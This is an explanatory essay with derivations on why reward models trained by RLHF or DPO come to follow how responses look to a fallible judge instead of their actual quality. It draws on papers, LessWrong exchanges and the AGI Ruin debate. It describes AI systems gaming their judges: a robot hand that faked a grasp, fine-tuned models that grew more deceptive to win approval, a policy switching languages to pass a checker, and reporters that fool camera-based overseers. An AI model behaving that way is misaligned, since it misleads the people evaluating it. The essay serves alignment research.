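# How reward learning comes to rely on what looks good to a judge instead of what is good

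## What a judge's labels record

Reward learning trains an AI system on judgements of its output, for tasks where nobody can write down a measure of success. A judge, either a person or another model, compares responses and picks the one that seems better. Developers fit a scoring rule to these choices, then train a language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers use versions of it to train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Judges make mistakes, and when these follow a pattern, the scoring rule can reproduce it.

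Suppose a judge compares two responses to the question of what `round(2.5)` returns in Python. The first says the answer is 3, because Python rounds halves up. The second says 2, adds that Python 3 seems to round a half to the nearest even number, and suggests running the line to make sure. The second response is correct. But a judge with half a minute and no way to run Python picks the first, because it sounds certain and matches the rounding taught in school.

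The learner receives the question, the two responses and one bit recording that the judge preferred the confident response. The data doesn't record that the judge spent half a minute on the comparison, or that the same judge would have chosen differently after typing ten characters into an interpreter.

### Actual quality, impression and correlation

Two numbers per response are enough to describe what went wrong. Actual quality, Q, is how good the response is by the standard the developers intend. The impression, J, is how good it looks to the judge, given the judge's time and information. J depends on the judge's situation as well as the text, so giving the judge an interpreter can change J without changing Q.

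Across a training set, a response's quality Q and the judge's impression of it J usually rise and fall together, since most of what makes a response better also makes it look better. The correlation ρ measures how closely they do so, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the average product of Q and J across responses, after each has been rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This correlation makes the impression a proxy, meaning a feature that predicts the labels in training but is not what the developers want rewarded.

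A high ρ still leaves room for trouble. Call a pair like the Python one, where the response that looks better is the worse one, a disagreement pair. If Q and J follow a joint normal distribution and somebody draws pairs at random, the share of disagreement pairs is

$$\frac{\arccos(\rho)}{\pi}$$

which comes to about 20% at ρ = 0.8, 10% at 0.95 and 4.5% at 0.99. Real data won't follow the bell curve exactly. Real pairs also come from one prompt at a time, so the ρ that counts is the one among responses to the same prompt, which can be lower than the figure for the whole pool. But the order of magnitude is worth remembering: a correlation that most people would call strong is compatible with one pair in five pointing the wrong way.

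### From choices to scores

A preference pair is two responses to one prompt plus a label for the one that the judge preferred. To turn a pile of such pairs into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s. Each response has a score r, and the probability that A beats B is the logistic function of the score difference:

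$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the judge has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change these chances.

A reward model is a network, typically a language model with a numerical output, that computes r for a prompt x and a response y. Training adjusts it to make the observed choices probable. For each pair, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

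$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

On the Python pair, a reward model has a loss of about 0.05 if it scores the wrong answer 3 points higher and about 3.05 if it scores the correct answer 3 points higher, so training will push it away from ranking the correct answer first. The developers then train the policy, the model that writes the responses, to score well under this reward model. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a learned reward of this kind as at best correlated with downstream quality.

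Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It treats the policy's own probabilities as scores, measured against a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the model from before training:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a different expression in place of r, so DPO and reward modeling extract the same information from the same labels.

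To get results by algebra, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, describe each response by a list of features and let the score be a weighted sum of them. DPO then reduces to logistic regression on the feature differences between the two responses. With only actual quality and impression on the list, the score difference between two responses is

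$$w_Q\,\Delta Q + w_J\,\Delta J$$

and $w_J$ is the model's reliance on the impression: how much the score moves when J changes and Q does not. A real network gets text, not a column of Q values and a column of J values, so this is a simplification, and a large one. It does make the question precise. Developers want $w_J$ to be zero.

Q does not appear in either loss as a target. The learner fits labels, so a great deal turns on what the labels follow.

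### When the labels follow the impression

When a judge picks between two responses, the label follows J, more or less by definition. The probability of choosing A is σ(k(J_A − J_B)), where k is how consistent the judge is. The label tends to be right when the better-looking response is also the better one, and wrong on disagreement pairs, where it is the worse one. This is called reward misspecification, because the training target differs from what the developers want even before any learning begins.

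Random errors, such as a judge occasionally clicking the wrong button, don't do this kind of damage. They push the observed preferences towards 50:50 without favouring any sort of response, and with enough data a learner can still recover the underlying preferences. The mistake on the Python pair is a systematic error. Confident wrong answers keep winning, so the error is predictable from the response itself, and a learner can lower its loss by fitting it like any other pattern.

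Image classifiers inherit errors from their labels in the same way, in a simpler setting. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), a discussion piece in the machine-learning journal Distill, considers a mediocre classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass as a frog. A new model trained on its labels will learn to call green things frogs. It will also do passably on a correctly labelled test set, because frogs do tend to sit on green things. A decent test score is therefore poor evidence that the new model has avoided the first one's error.

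The best-known case in reward learning is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Human judges compared video clips of its attempts, and the hand ended up hovering between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be grasping it.

IBM's *When AI competes, truth may become a bargaining chip* describes a more recent experiment by Batu El and colleagues at Stanford, in which two language models wrote competing sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts. A simulated audience, run on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, picked the winner of each round, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the winning texts. Sales performance rose by 6.3% and deceptive claims by 14%. Vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, although the instructions told the models to stick to the facts. The audience's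 approval was the only training signal, so the labels recorded the impression a text made, and accuracy affected them only as far as the audience noticed it. A written instruction to be truthful was too weak to offset these labels, though the experiment can't show how often ordinary preference data are like this.

### When the labels follow actual quality

Labels follow quality only if each pair is judged using something other than how the responses look, such as a test suite, an answer key, or an expert with a day to check them. Suppose every label is correct. The impression a response would make on an ordinary, hurried judge is still correlated with quality in the data, so it still predicts the labels, and a learner may rely on it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the training target was fine but the model generalized from it in an unwanted direction.

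The textbook example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. A comment on the LessWrong post *3 levels of threat obfuscation* describes the general pattern, in which developers want the agent to pursue X (get the coin), Y (reach the right-hand side) goes along with X throughout training, and the agent may end up pursuing Y or some mixture of the two. The CoinRun agent was never rewarded for the wrong thing. It also doesn't need to know it is in training, because pursuing Y works there.

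*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026), a blog post about their paper analyzing DPO, argues that preference learning leaves a model with some weight on features that merely correlate with true value. This happens even under conditions chosen to favor the developer, in which the labels never point the wrong way, the supply of data is unlimited, and no combination of irrelevant features matches true value perfectly. The proof assumes a weighted-sum score and small changes during training, so it is a result about a simplified learner.

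In experiments on language models, the harm is less consistent. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tests DPO and two other training methods on synthetic tasks in mathematics, instruction-following and question answering over documents, with the degree of spurious correlation set at either 10% or 90%. The models often did worse at 90%, but not always, and the most robust method varied by task. Correct labels therefore don't guarantee that a model will ignore the proxy.

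### How to tell which situation a dataset is in

A judge who labels by actual quality (Q) and one who labels by impression (J) produce mostly identical datasets. Suppose there are 10,000 random pairs with ρ = 0.8 and, for simplicity, no random error in the labels. On roughly 7,950 pairs, the better response also looks better, so both judges give the same label. They differ only on the remaining 2,050, where every label that follows J is wrong. A dataset with no disagreement pairs would have only correct labels, and nobody could tell from the labels alone whether the judge had followed Q or J.

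Moya and colleagues assume that human preferences stay the same when a response's spurious features change but the features that determine its value do not. They call this assumption invariance. To test whether it holds for a judge, we can rewrite the hesitant Python answer in a confident voice without changing its content, then ask the judge to choose again. If the choice flips, invariance fails for that judge, and the labels at least partly follow the impression the answer makes.

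Some of the paper's own examples violate invariance. One is annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses at fixed content quality, which the paper gives as a source of spurious features. The paper also presents length bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as failures that its theory explains. Part of each may well arise with correct labels, but where judges reward length or flattery directly, the labels are already wrong and the theorem's assumption doesn't hold. Anyone applying the paper to a dataset of ordinary human choices should first check whether the judges rewarded such features directly.

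### The exchange under the tie-training post

In the LessWrong comments on Thornley and colleagues' post, in July and August 2026, a reader asked for a practical example in which their method, which adds pairs of equally good responses to the training data, would move a model from "looks good to a fallible judge" towards "is good". Thornley described a set of prompts with several responses each, where every response has an "actually good" score and a "looks good" score, and the two are correlated. He wrote that ordinary training will put weight on the "looks good" score even if the preference data match actual goodness perfectly. This is goal misgeneralization, which he said the method was meant to address.

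The commenter had a different problem in mind, in which the judge labels the data by how good a response looks at low effort, and this impression correlates with actual quality at about 0.8. The learner then puts nearly all its weight on the low-effort impression, because once that is known, actual quality adds no information about the label. This is reward misspecification, and the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. It doesn't depend on the 0.8 correlation, which only determines how many labels are wrong, about one in five by the formula above.

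The commenter also proposed a way to find pairs of roughly equal quality, even though nobody has direct access to Q. A more careful judge forms an impression that correlates with Q at perhaps 0.95, though its errors strongly resemble the hurried judge's. Pairs that tie on this careful impression would be roughly tied on quality too. Thornley agreed that training on such pairs can reduce the weight on the hurried impression, but said it can't make the model track quality better than the careful impression does. The commenter thought the idea might make sense and wanted a real test before drawing conclusions.

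The resemblance between the two sets of errors deserved more attention, because an audit that compares hurried labels with careful ones can't detect the errors they share. Under the same normal assumption, careful labels would be wrong on about 10% of pairs, compared with 20% for hurried labels. In the extreme case where the careful judge makes the same errors in a milder form, the two judges would disagree on about 10% of all pairs and both be wrong on another 10%, so the audit would find only about half of the hurried judge's mistakes.

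### What the distinction changes in practice

The most common test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source as its training data. If the labels follow the judge's impression at ρ = 0.8, a model that tracked actual quality perfectly would agree with only about 80% of them, while a model that perfectly imitated the judge's impression would agree with 100%. A team that picks the model with the highest held-out accuracy will pick the imitation. If the labels follow actual quality, the two figures are reversed and the team will pick the right model. Even then, held-out accuracy doesn't measure how a model that gets most pairs right would behave if looks and quality disagreed more often than they did in training.

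The two problems also need different remedies. Where judges label by impression, money is best spent on more time per pair, tools for checking, and experts for the pairs that need them. More labels from the same hurried judge will only repeat the same errors. Where the labels are already correct, paying experts to review them will produce the same labels, so the team needs to change which pairs are in the data. Most collections of human preferences probably have some of each problem, since judges check what is easy to check and go by looks for the rest. For such a collection, it makes sense to start by paying for a small, properly verified sample, with enough pairs where looks and quality disagree to show which one the ordinary labels followed.

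## Predicting the weights when labels follow the impression

The commenter under the tie-training post expected a learner trained on a hurried judge's labels to put nearly all its weight on the hurried impression, and a few lines of algebra confirm this.

### Deriving the weights

As before, Q and J each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Start with the simplest kind of label, a numerical score from a judge who reports the impression exactly, so that the label is J itself. The learner predicts the label with a weighted sum of the two features and looks for the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible:

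$$\mathbb{E}\big[(J - w_Q Q - w_J J)^2\big]$$

At the best weights, the leftover error can't correlate with either feature, because if it did, changing that feature's weight would reduce the error further. This condition gives one equation for J and one for Q:

$$w_J + \rho\, w_Q = 1, \qquad \rho\, w_J + w_Q = \rho$$

Multiplying the equation for J by ρ and subtracting it from the equation for Q leaves

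$$(1-\rho^2)\, w_Q = 0$$

For any ρ strictly between −1 and 1, this means that Q gets a weight of 0 and J gets a weight of 1.

This holds even at ρ = 0.99, where quality alone predicts the label very well, because a regression weight measures what a feature adds when the other features are already included. Similarly, knowing the true temperature doesn't help someone predict a faulty thermometer's reading if they can already see the reading.

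The same thing happens when the judge makes Bradley-Terry choices based on the impression, with consistency k. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the real ones, and a weighted sum can match them exactly by giving J a weight of k and Q a weight of 0. If the judge always picks the option with the higher J, there is no best finite weight, because a larger weight on J always lowers the loss further, but Q still gets no share of the weight. The derivation doesn't need Q and J to follow bell curves, only to be less than perfectly correlated.

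This prediction assumes that the network can read both features without error, can represent both, and has ample data. If it reads J with error, Q can help fill in what is missing and will get some weight. The next section works this out for the opposite kind of label. If the network can't represent what impresses a judge, it has to rely on whatever it can represent.

A large language model can probably represent both quality and impression, but representing quality doesn't make the score depend on it. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), Wentworth expects a system trained on human ratings of happiness to form a roughly human concept of happiness even without labelled examples. He still expects training to aim the system at the rating process, because wherever ratings and happiness differ in training, it gets more reward by following the ratings.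 Similarly, Q is available to the regression from the start but ends up with a weight of zero.

### What the correlation does change

The correlation determines how much accuracy a learner would lose by using quality instead of the impression. Suppose the developers could force the learner to ignore J. Its best prediction of the label would be ρQ, with a squared error of 1 − ρ² as a share of the variance in the labels. If it ranked pairs by Q, it would contradict the judge on every disagreement pair. The table gives both kinds of error, again for a joint normal distribution.

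| Correlation ρ | Squared error when predicting from Q alone, 1 − ρ² | Share of disagreement pairs, arccos(ρ)/π |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 20.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 10.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 4.5% |

The two costs fall at very different speeds. Between ρ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.99, the squared error drops by a factor of 18 and the share of disagreement pairs by a factor of only 4.5. (Near ρ = 1 the share is roughly the square root of the error, divided by π.)

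But the mistakes get milder as the correlation ρ rises. The average gap in quality between the two responses is 1.13 standard deviations over all random pairs. On disagreement pairs it is 0.55 at ρ = 0.8, 0.28 at 0.95 and 0.13 at 0.99. So at a very high correlation, a reward model that follows the impression will rarely prefer a much worse response, as long as the responses resemble those in the training data, though a policy trained against that reward model may produce responses that don't.

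The squared error in the table is the learner's penalty for tracking quality. At ρ = 0.8, the penalty is more than a third of the variance in the labels, and any reasonable training run will reduce it. At ρ = 0.99, it is only 2%, and training can easily end before the learner has reduced it much.

### When training leaves the choice open

At ρ = 1 the equations for J and Q both reduce to the requirement that the two weights add up to 1. Any split of the weight between quality and the impression, including all of it on either one, therefore predicts the labels equally well. Wentworth makes the same point about ratings and happiness. If the two match perfectly in training, the data fit both, and the choice between them depends on other influences, such as a bias towards simpler rules. If the match is imperfect, he expects training to favour the ratings.

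In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a version of this problem in which a model predicts what cameras will show and people pick plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those plans work by tampering with the cameras. *ELK Proposal*, a later post, considers a system that has to report whether a diamond is safe. Its reporter could translate what the system knows into an honest answer, or it could say what a human would conclude from the video. If people labelled every training example correctly, both reporters would have the lowest possible loss. But adding a single scene in which the video fools the labeller would give the reporter that imitates the human a lower loss than the honest one, because the label records what the human thought.

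Real datasets usually contain some disagreement pairs, but there may be too few of them to settle the matter. At ρ = 0.99, a hundred random pairs contain four or five. If the judge also makes random slips, those few pairs are weak evidence. For scores with a random error of one standard deviation, the uncertainty in the estimated weight on Q, as a standard error from n scores, is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(1-\rho^2)}}$$

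Bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 280 scores at ρ = 0.8, about 1,000 at 0.95 and about 5,000 at 0.99.

Stopping early has a similar effect, even with unlimited data. Take gradient descent on the squared error, starting with both weights at zero. Both features predict the label, so both weights rise at first. After a training time t (the number of small steps multiplied by their size), the weights satisfy

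$$w_J + w_Q = 1 - e^{-(1+\rho)t}, \qquad w_J - w_Q = 1 - e^{-(1-\rho)t}$$

The sum of the weights converges faster than the difference between them, by a factor of 199 at ρ = 0.99. By t = 3, the weights are 0.51 on the impression and 0.48 on quality, and the squared error has fallen from 1 to about 0.005. The weight on quality doesn't drop to 0.05 until t is about 230, compared with about 12 at ρ = 0.8.

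At ρ = 0.99, the loss curve flattens near t = 3, and someone might reasonably stop training there. Quality would then have almost half the weight in the model, but only by luck, and further training on the same labels would slowly undo this. The even split also depends on the two features being equally easy to learn, which real networks don't guarantee.

### Random error and systematic error

A judge's impression contains a part that follows quality and a part that doesn't. With E for the part unrelated to quality, such as a liking for a confident tone, and ε for random slips, the label is

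$$\text{label} = \underbrace{\rho\, Q + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; E}_{J} \;+\; \varepsilon$$

Averaging the scores of many judges with the same tastes removes ε but leaves E untouched.

With more labels, the learner therefore fits the systematic error more precisely. At ρ = 0.8, with slips of one standard deviation, its estimate of the weight on Q has a margin of about 0.33 either side of zero after 100 scores and about 0.03 after 10,000. The extra 9,900 labels mainly strengthen the evidence that quality doesn't affect the score once the impression is known.

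Hiring more judges helps only if their errors differ. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that judges who work under the same conditions may share errors caused by their state while labelling. Such errors push preferences in a consistent direction and concentrate on the prompts where the judge's state matters most. The paper argues that a reward model would probably learn these errors and that a larger dataset alone probably would not help. This agrees with the algebra, but the argument relies on results from other kinds of supervised learning and still needs a direct test on reward models.

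There is good evidence that learners can cope with a lot of random error in their labels. Image classifiers can learn to recognize handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label stays a little more common than any single wrong one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomly corrupted a growing share of a reward model's training labels and measured its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test on which guessing scores 50%. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels corrupted, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three quarters. It fell to 53.2% only when every label was random. Accuracy fell faster on the harder chat comparisons, from 67.8% with a quarter of the labels corrupted to 54.8% with three quarters.

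*Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested what it calls systematic shift noise, an error in how judges use the rating scale, and found almost no effect. This is consistent with the derivation, because a reward model learns a harmful error only if the error varies with something in the response, and a judge who rates too generously needn't favour one sort of response over another.

Random error isn't always harmless either. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) trained rewards for simulated robots on preferences from a simulated user who sometimes erred at random, and more of this noisy data appeared to make the results worse. In a feeding task with distracting features, the reward learned from noisy preferences was closer to the true reward than the one learned from error-free preferences on the kind of behaviour seen in reward training,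 but further from it on the behaviour that reinforcement learning then produced. So the claim that random error averages out applies to a learner with the right features and enough data. A network that can rely on distracting features may be far from that ideal without this showing on its training distribution.

A systematic error in the labels also does less harm if the policy can't exploit it for reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with automatic checkers, describes a case in which the tests for MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the reward in training but didn't change accuracy on held-out problems, and the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 training steps. In another case, a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

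The same review reports that training with judges who were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while training with judges who were at least 92% accurate improved it. By the table above, a judge with ρ = 0.8 picks the better of two random responses 79.5% of the time, and one with ρ = 0.95 does so 89.9% of the time. Accuracy at grading single answers isn't the same as accuracy at comparing pairs, so these thresholds may not carry over. Still, they suggest that whether training helps can depend on whether the judge is hurried or careful, even though both judges' labels lead to a weight of zero on quality.

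### Yudkowsky's version and the replies to it

The best-known statement of the problem is item 20 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that the best explanation of their answers therefore predicts the errors too. This is the derivation above in words. He adds that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized the rewards people assign would kill them.

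The algebra supports the claim about prediction but can't support the claim about death, which also depends on how wrong the ratings are outside the training data and how hard a system pursues high ratings.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects eight team members' views on MIRI's list. One mostly agreed with item 20 but called it misleading, since a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model can't easily exploit the overseer's errors. Another agreed with the wording but found it unclear whether developers could build enough self-correction into the parts of human feedback that matter most. Both accept that the learner will follow the judge. They hope for a better judge, which here means a J with a higher ρ and errors that are harder to produce on purpose, but the weights would still be 1 and 0.

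Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. Wentworth replies that a rough approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are far off in some situations. One of his examples is a day at a theme park, where waiting in line takes up 95% of the time but perhaps 30% of the memory, so a rating given afterwards would miss most of what the day was like. A high ρ doesn't rule this problem out, because ρ is an average over the training responses and can be high even if looks and quality are barely related in some region.

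Wentworth also points out that item 20 describes what happens if a system optimizes hard for human ratings, but leaves open whether training on ratings produces such a system. A reward model with all its weight on J only scores outputs, and doesn't determine what a policy does with those scores.

Tyre raises a further doubt, based on the order in which a system learns things. Early in training, before it has a detailed picture of how people rate, it may learn simpler rules, such as not hurting anyone, and some of them may last. The gradient descent example supports this somewhat, because the weight on quality rises early and can take a long time to fall. It does eventually fall if the labels keep contradicting it, so whether the simpler rules last depends on training ending in time or on there being few contradictions. Tyre grants that these rules might disappear entirely in the limit of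 training, unless the system lacks the computing capacity to do without them.

OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments give some idea of how far real training gets. The researchers trained strong language models on labels from a weaker model and then checked the results against the correct answers. According to a rough reading of the charts for the language tasks, the weak model was right about 60% of the time. The strong model agreed with about 90% of its correct labels and about 70% of its wrong ones. That makes the strong model wrong on about 34% of cases:

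$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.34$$

The strong model did better than its teacher, since a perfect imitation of the labels would have been wrong on 40%, and students with more computing power copied fewer of the mistakes. This departs from the idealized result, but 28 of the strong model's 34 percentage points of error still came from copying the weak model's errors. Developers who count on a capable model to overcome errors in its labels can expect some help from this effect, but on these figures it is far from enough.

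### When some of the judges see actual quality

Many datasets mix labels from different sources. Suppose a share p of the scores comes from experts who report actual quality, the rest comes from hurried judges who report their impression, and nothing in the data tells the learner which is which. For a response with a given quality and impression, the average label is

$$p\,Q + (1-p)\,J$$

Squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average label, so the weights are p on quality and 1 − p on the impression. These weights again don't depend on ρ, as long as it is below 1.

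A team that pays for expert scores on 30% of its data will get a weight of 0.3 on quality and 0.7 on impression. Whether that is enough for the better answer to score higher depends on the pair. Suppose the correct answer about `round(2.5)` is ahead by 2 in quality and behind by 1 in impression. The difference in predicted scores is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, so the confident wrong answer still scores slightly higher. For this pair, the correct answer scores higher once experts supply more than a third of the scores.

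Choices work differently because they record which response won but not by how much. Suppose the experts always pick the better response and the hurried judges always pick the better-looking one. When the two groups disagree on a pair, the better response gets a share p of the labels, no matter how much better it is. The most accurate prediction is the majority's choice, which is the hurried judges' choice on every such pair if p is 0.4 and the experts' choice on every such pair if p is 0.6.

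Experiments on handwritten digits show the same kind of threshold. When researchers biased the labelling errors towards particular wrong digits, accuracy stayed near 90% while the correct label was still slightly more common than any wrong one. It fell to about 50% when the most common wrong label became as common as the correct one.

A Bradley-Terry reward model that uses a weighted sum changes more gradually. Its loss is high for confident mistakes, so the fitted model gives weight to both Q and J. If Q and J follow a joint normal distribution, the weights are in the ratio p to 1 − p, just as they are for scores. At ρ = 0.8 and p = 0.4, this model ranks about 40% of the disagreement pairs correctly, compared with none for a model that follows the impression alone. Yet the weighted model agrees with only 52% of the labels on those pairs, against 60% for the impression alone, so selecting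 by held-out accuracy would again pick the wrong model.

The majority rule assumes that judges have strong preferences. Suppose instead that the hurried judges are close to indifferent on some pair and pick the wrong answer only 55% of the time, while experts pick the right one 95% of the time. Then even if experts supply only 40% of the labels, the right answer gets 65% of all labels (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.45).

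For choices, only the experts' share of the labels on disagreement pairs matters, because both kinds of judge give the same label on all other pairs. Among 100,000 random pairs at ρ = 0.8, about 20,500 are disagreement pairs. If experts replace the hurried labels on 10,000 pairs picked at random, they supply 10% of the labels on the disagreement pairs. If they instead replace the labels on 10,000 disagreement pairs, they supply 49%. Both approaches use the same number of expert labels, but the second requires finding the disagreement pairs first.

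This changes if the reward model can distinguish between the judges. Suppose the experts labelled only the medical prompts and the hurried judges labelled everything else. A flexible reward model can then lower its loss by following quality on medical prompts and the impression on the others, without compromising between the two. The experts' labels would then not help with the Python question, and a test on held-out medical pairs would not reveal the problem.

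## Predicting the weights when labels follow actual quality

If a team pays for proper checking and every label follows actual quality, we can reuse the derivation for labels that follow the impression, with Q and J swapped. It gives a weight of 1 on quality and 0 on the impression, as long as the correlation between the two is below 1. But in a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Moya and colleagues claim that DPO puts weight on spurious features even with such labels, no matter how much data it has.

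These two results conflict. If the first is right, correct labels are enough, given enough data. If the second is right, they never are.

### The theorem and its two channels

The vector μ is the average, over all preference pairs, of the winner's features minus the loser's. The matrix Σ holds the average products of these differences, which show how much each feature varies between two responses and how closely the features move together. The vector θ holds the learner's weights on the features, measured relative to the reference model.

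Each pair pushes θ towards the winner's features with a force of 1 − σ(βθ·Δφ), where Δφ is the difference in features for that pair. The force starts at ½ and shrinks as the model grows surer of the label. While the margin βθ·Δφ is small, the force is close to ½ − ¼βθ·Δφ. (The error is under 0.02 for margins up to 1 and under 0.12 for margins up to 2.) The average push is then zero when

$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

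With only quality and impression as features, and each difference rescaled to have a mean square of 1, the weight on the impression comes out as

$$w_J = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_J - \rho\,\mu_Q}{1-\rho^2}$$

The μ_J term is what the paper calls mean bias, meaning that preferred responses look better on average than rejected ones. The ρμ_Q term is correlation leakage, which arises because looks and quality are correlated. By Theorem 4.1, if μ_J or ρ is nonzero, the weight on the impression is "generically" nonzero too. "Generically" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so drawing μ and Σ at random has zero probability of producing one. According to the proof, an exception requires the two terms to cancel exactly.

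### Why the terms cancel when the labels are right

But μ and Σ come from a judge's choices rather than a random draw, and a judge who follows quality alone always produces the exact cancellation.

Let the judge make Bradley-Terry choices with true weights θ†, which are zero on every feature except quality. If two responses differ by d, the first wins with probability σ(θ†·d) and contributes d to the average. Otherwise it contributes −d. The expected contribution is (2σ(θ†·d) − 1)d, which for small margins is about ½(θ†·d)d. Averaging over pairs gives

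$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Sigma\,\theta^\dagger \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Sigma\,\theta = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\,\theta^\dagger \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{\theta^\dagger}{\beta}$$

The learned weights are the true weights up to a constant, so a zero stays a zero.

For example, if ρ = 0.8, β = 1 and the true weight on quality is 0.5, winners lead by 0.25 in quality and by 0.2 in impression. Mean bias contributes 2 × 0.2 / 0.36, or about 1.11, to the weight on the impression. Correlation leakage contributes −1.11, so the two cancel and that weight is zero. The weight on quality is 0.5, matching its true value.

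The result also holds without the small-margin approximation. DPO is still a logistic regression, and with enough data it recovers the weights of a judge whose choices follow the logistic formula. If Q and J follow a joint normal distribution, the weight on the impression is zero for any judge whose choices depend only on quality, including one who always picks the better response. Some weight can remain if the impression rises nonlinearly with quality and the judge's choices don't fit the logistic formula, but that is a narrower claim than the theorem's.

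With μ_J = 0 in the example above, only the leakage term is left, and the weight on the impression is −1.11, so the model would score responses lower for looking good. Because looks and quality correlate at 0.8, winners could have no lead in looks only if the judge had also marked responses down for looking good. With ρ = 0 and a positive μ_J, winners look better for reasons unrelated to quality, so the judge must have been rewarding looks. Either channel on its own therefore implies a judge who violates the paper's invariance assumption.

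### The paper's reply and its simulations

In their discussion, Moya and colleagues note that the theory doesn't need a Bradley-Terry judge, because it depends only on the statistics of the feature differences. That is true of the equation. But the statistics also contain information about the judge. If the winner-minus-loser differences follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance C, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the first of two responses won:

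$$P(A \succ B \mid d) = \sigma\big(2\,\mu^\top C^{-1} d\big)$$

This is a Bradley-Terry judge with weights 2C⁻¹μ. Someone who picks μ and C freely therefore unintentionally picks a judge, and that judge almost always puts nonzero weight on the spurious features.

One of the paper's simulations, labelled no_BT, has this form. The researchers drew feature differences from a normal distribution with a nonzero mean and an arbitrary covariance, and the spurious weights rose to the predicted level. The learner had recovered the preferences implied by the data. In a second simulation, BT_full, the features were independent and the judge's choices explicitly depended on the spurious ones, which is reward misspecification. Appendix F.1.1 describes a similar setup for the main linear dataset. The spurious features come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the labels depend on the full feature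 difference, with true weights that have both a causal and a spurious component. Unless the spurious component is zero, as the paper's theory section requires, those labels do not follow actual quality alone.

BT_causal is the simulation that fits the claim. Its features are correlated, and the judge uses only the causal ones. The spurious weights overshot the level the formulas predict, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this to margins that had grown past 1, where the approximation fails.

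Unfinished training would look the same, because gradient descent first raises both weights and only later lowers the unwanted one, as it does with impression labels. In the squared-error version at ρ = 0.8, the impression's weight peaks at 0.34 and falls to 0.05 at a training time of about 12. The BT_causal settings (steps of size 0.005, β = 0.5) amount to a training time of about 5, or about 9 if the individual responses, rather than their differences, have variance 1. The impression's weight would still be 0.20 at the first of these times and 0.08 at the second. Large margins would slow the decline further.

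So the theorem doesn't prove that correct labels make reward learning rely on the impression. The conclusion may still hold for real systems, for a reason not yet included in the two-feature model.

### When the learner reads quality with error

A real network has to work out quality from the text, which may be much harder than noticing a confident tone. Suppose its reading of quality is X = Q + e, where e is a random error with variance s², while it reads the impression exactly. The label is still Q. The same condition on the leftover error as before now gives

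$$(1+s^2)\,w_X + \rho\,w_J = 1, \qquad \rho\,w_X + w_J = \rho$$

Solving for the weights gives

$$w_X = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1+s^2-\rho^2}, \qquad w_J = \frac{\rho\,s^2}{1+s^2-\rho^2}$$

This time the correlation ρ matters a great deal, and the weight on the impression is zero only if ρ or s² is zero. The table uses s² = 0.25, which gives the reading X a correlation of 0.89 with actual quality. Assuming a joint normal distribution, the last two columns give the share of random pairs that the model ranks correctly, first with ρ as in training and then with its sign reversed.

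| Correlation ρ | Weight on the reading of quality | Weight on the impression | Pairs ranked correctly, as in training | Pairs ranked correctly, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 86% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 87% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 91% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 96% | 5% |

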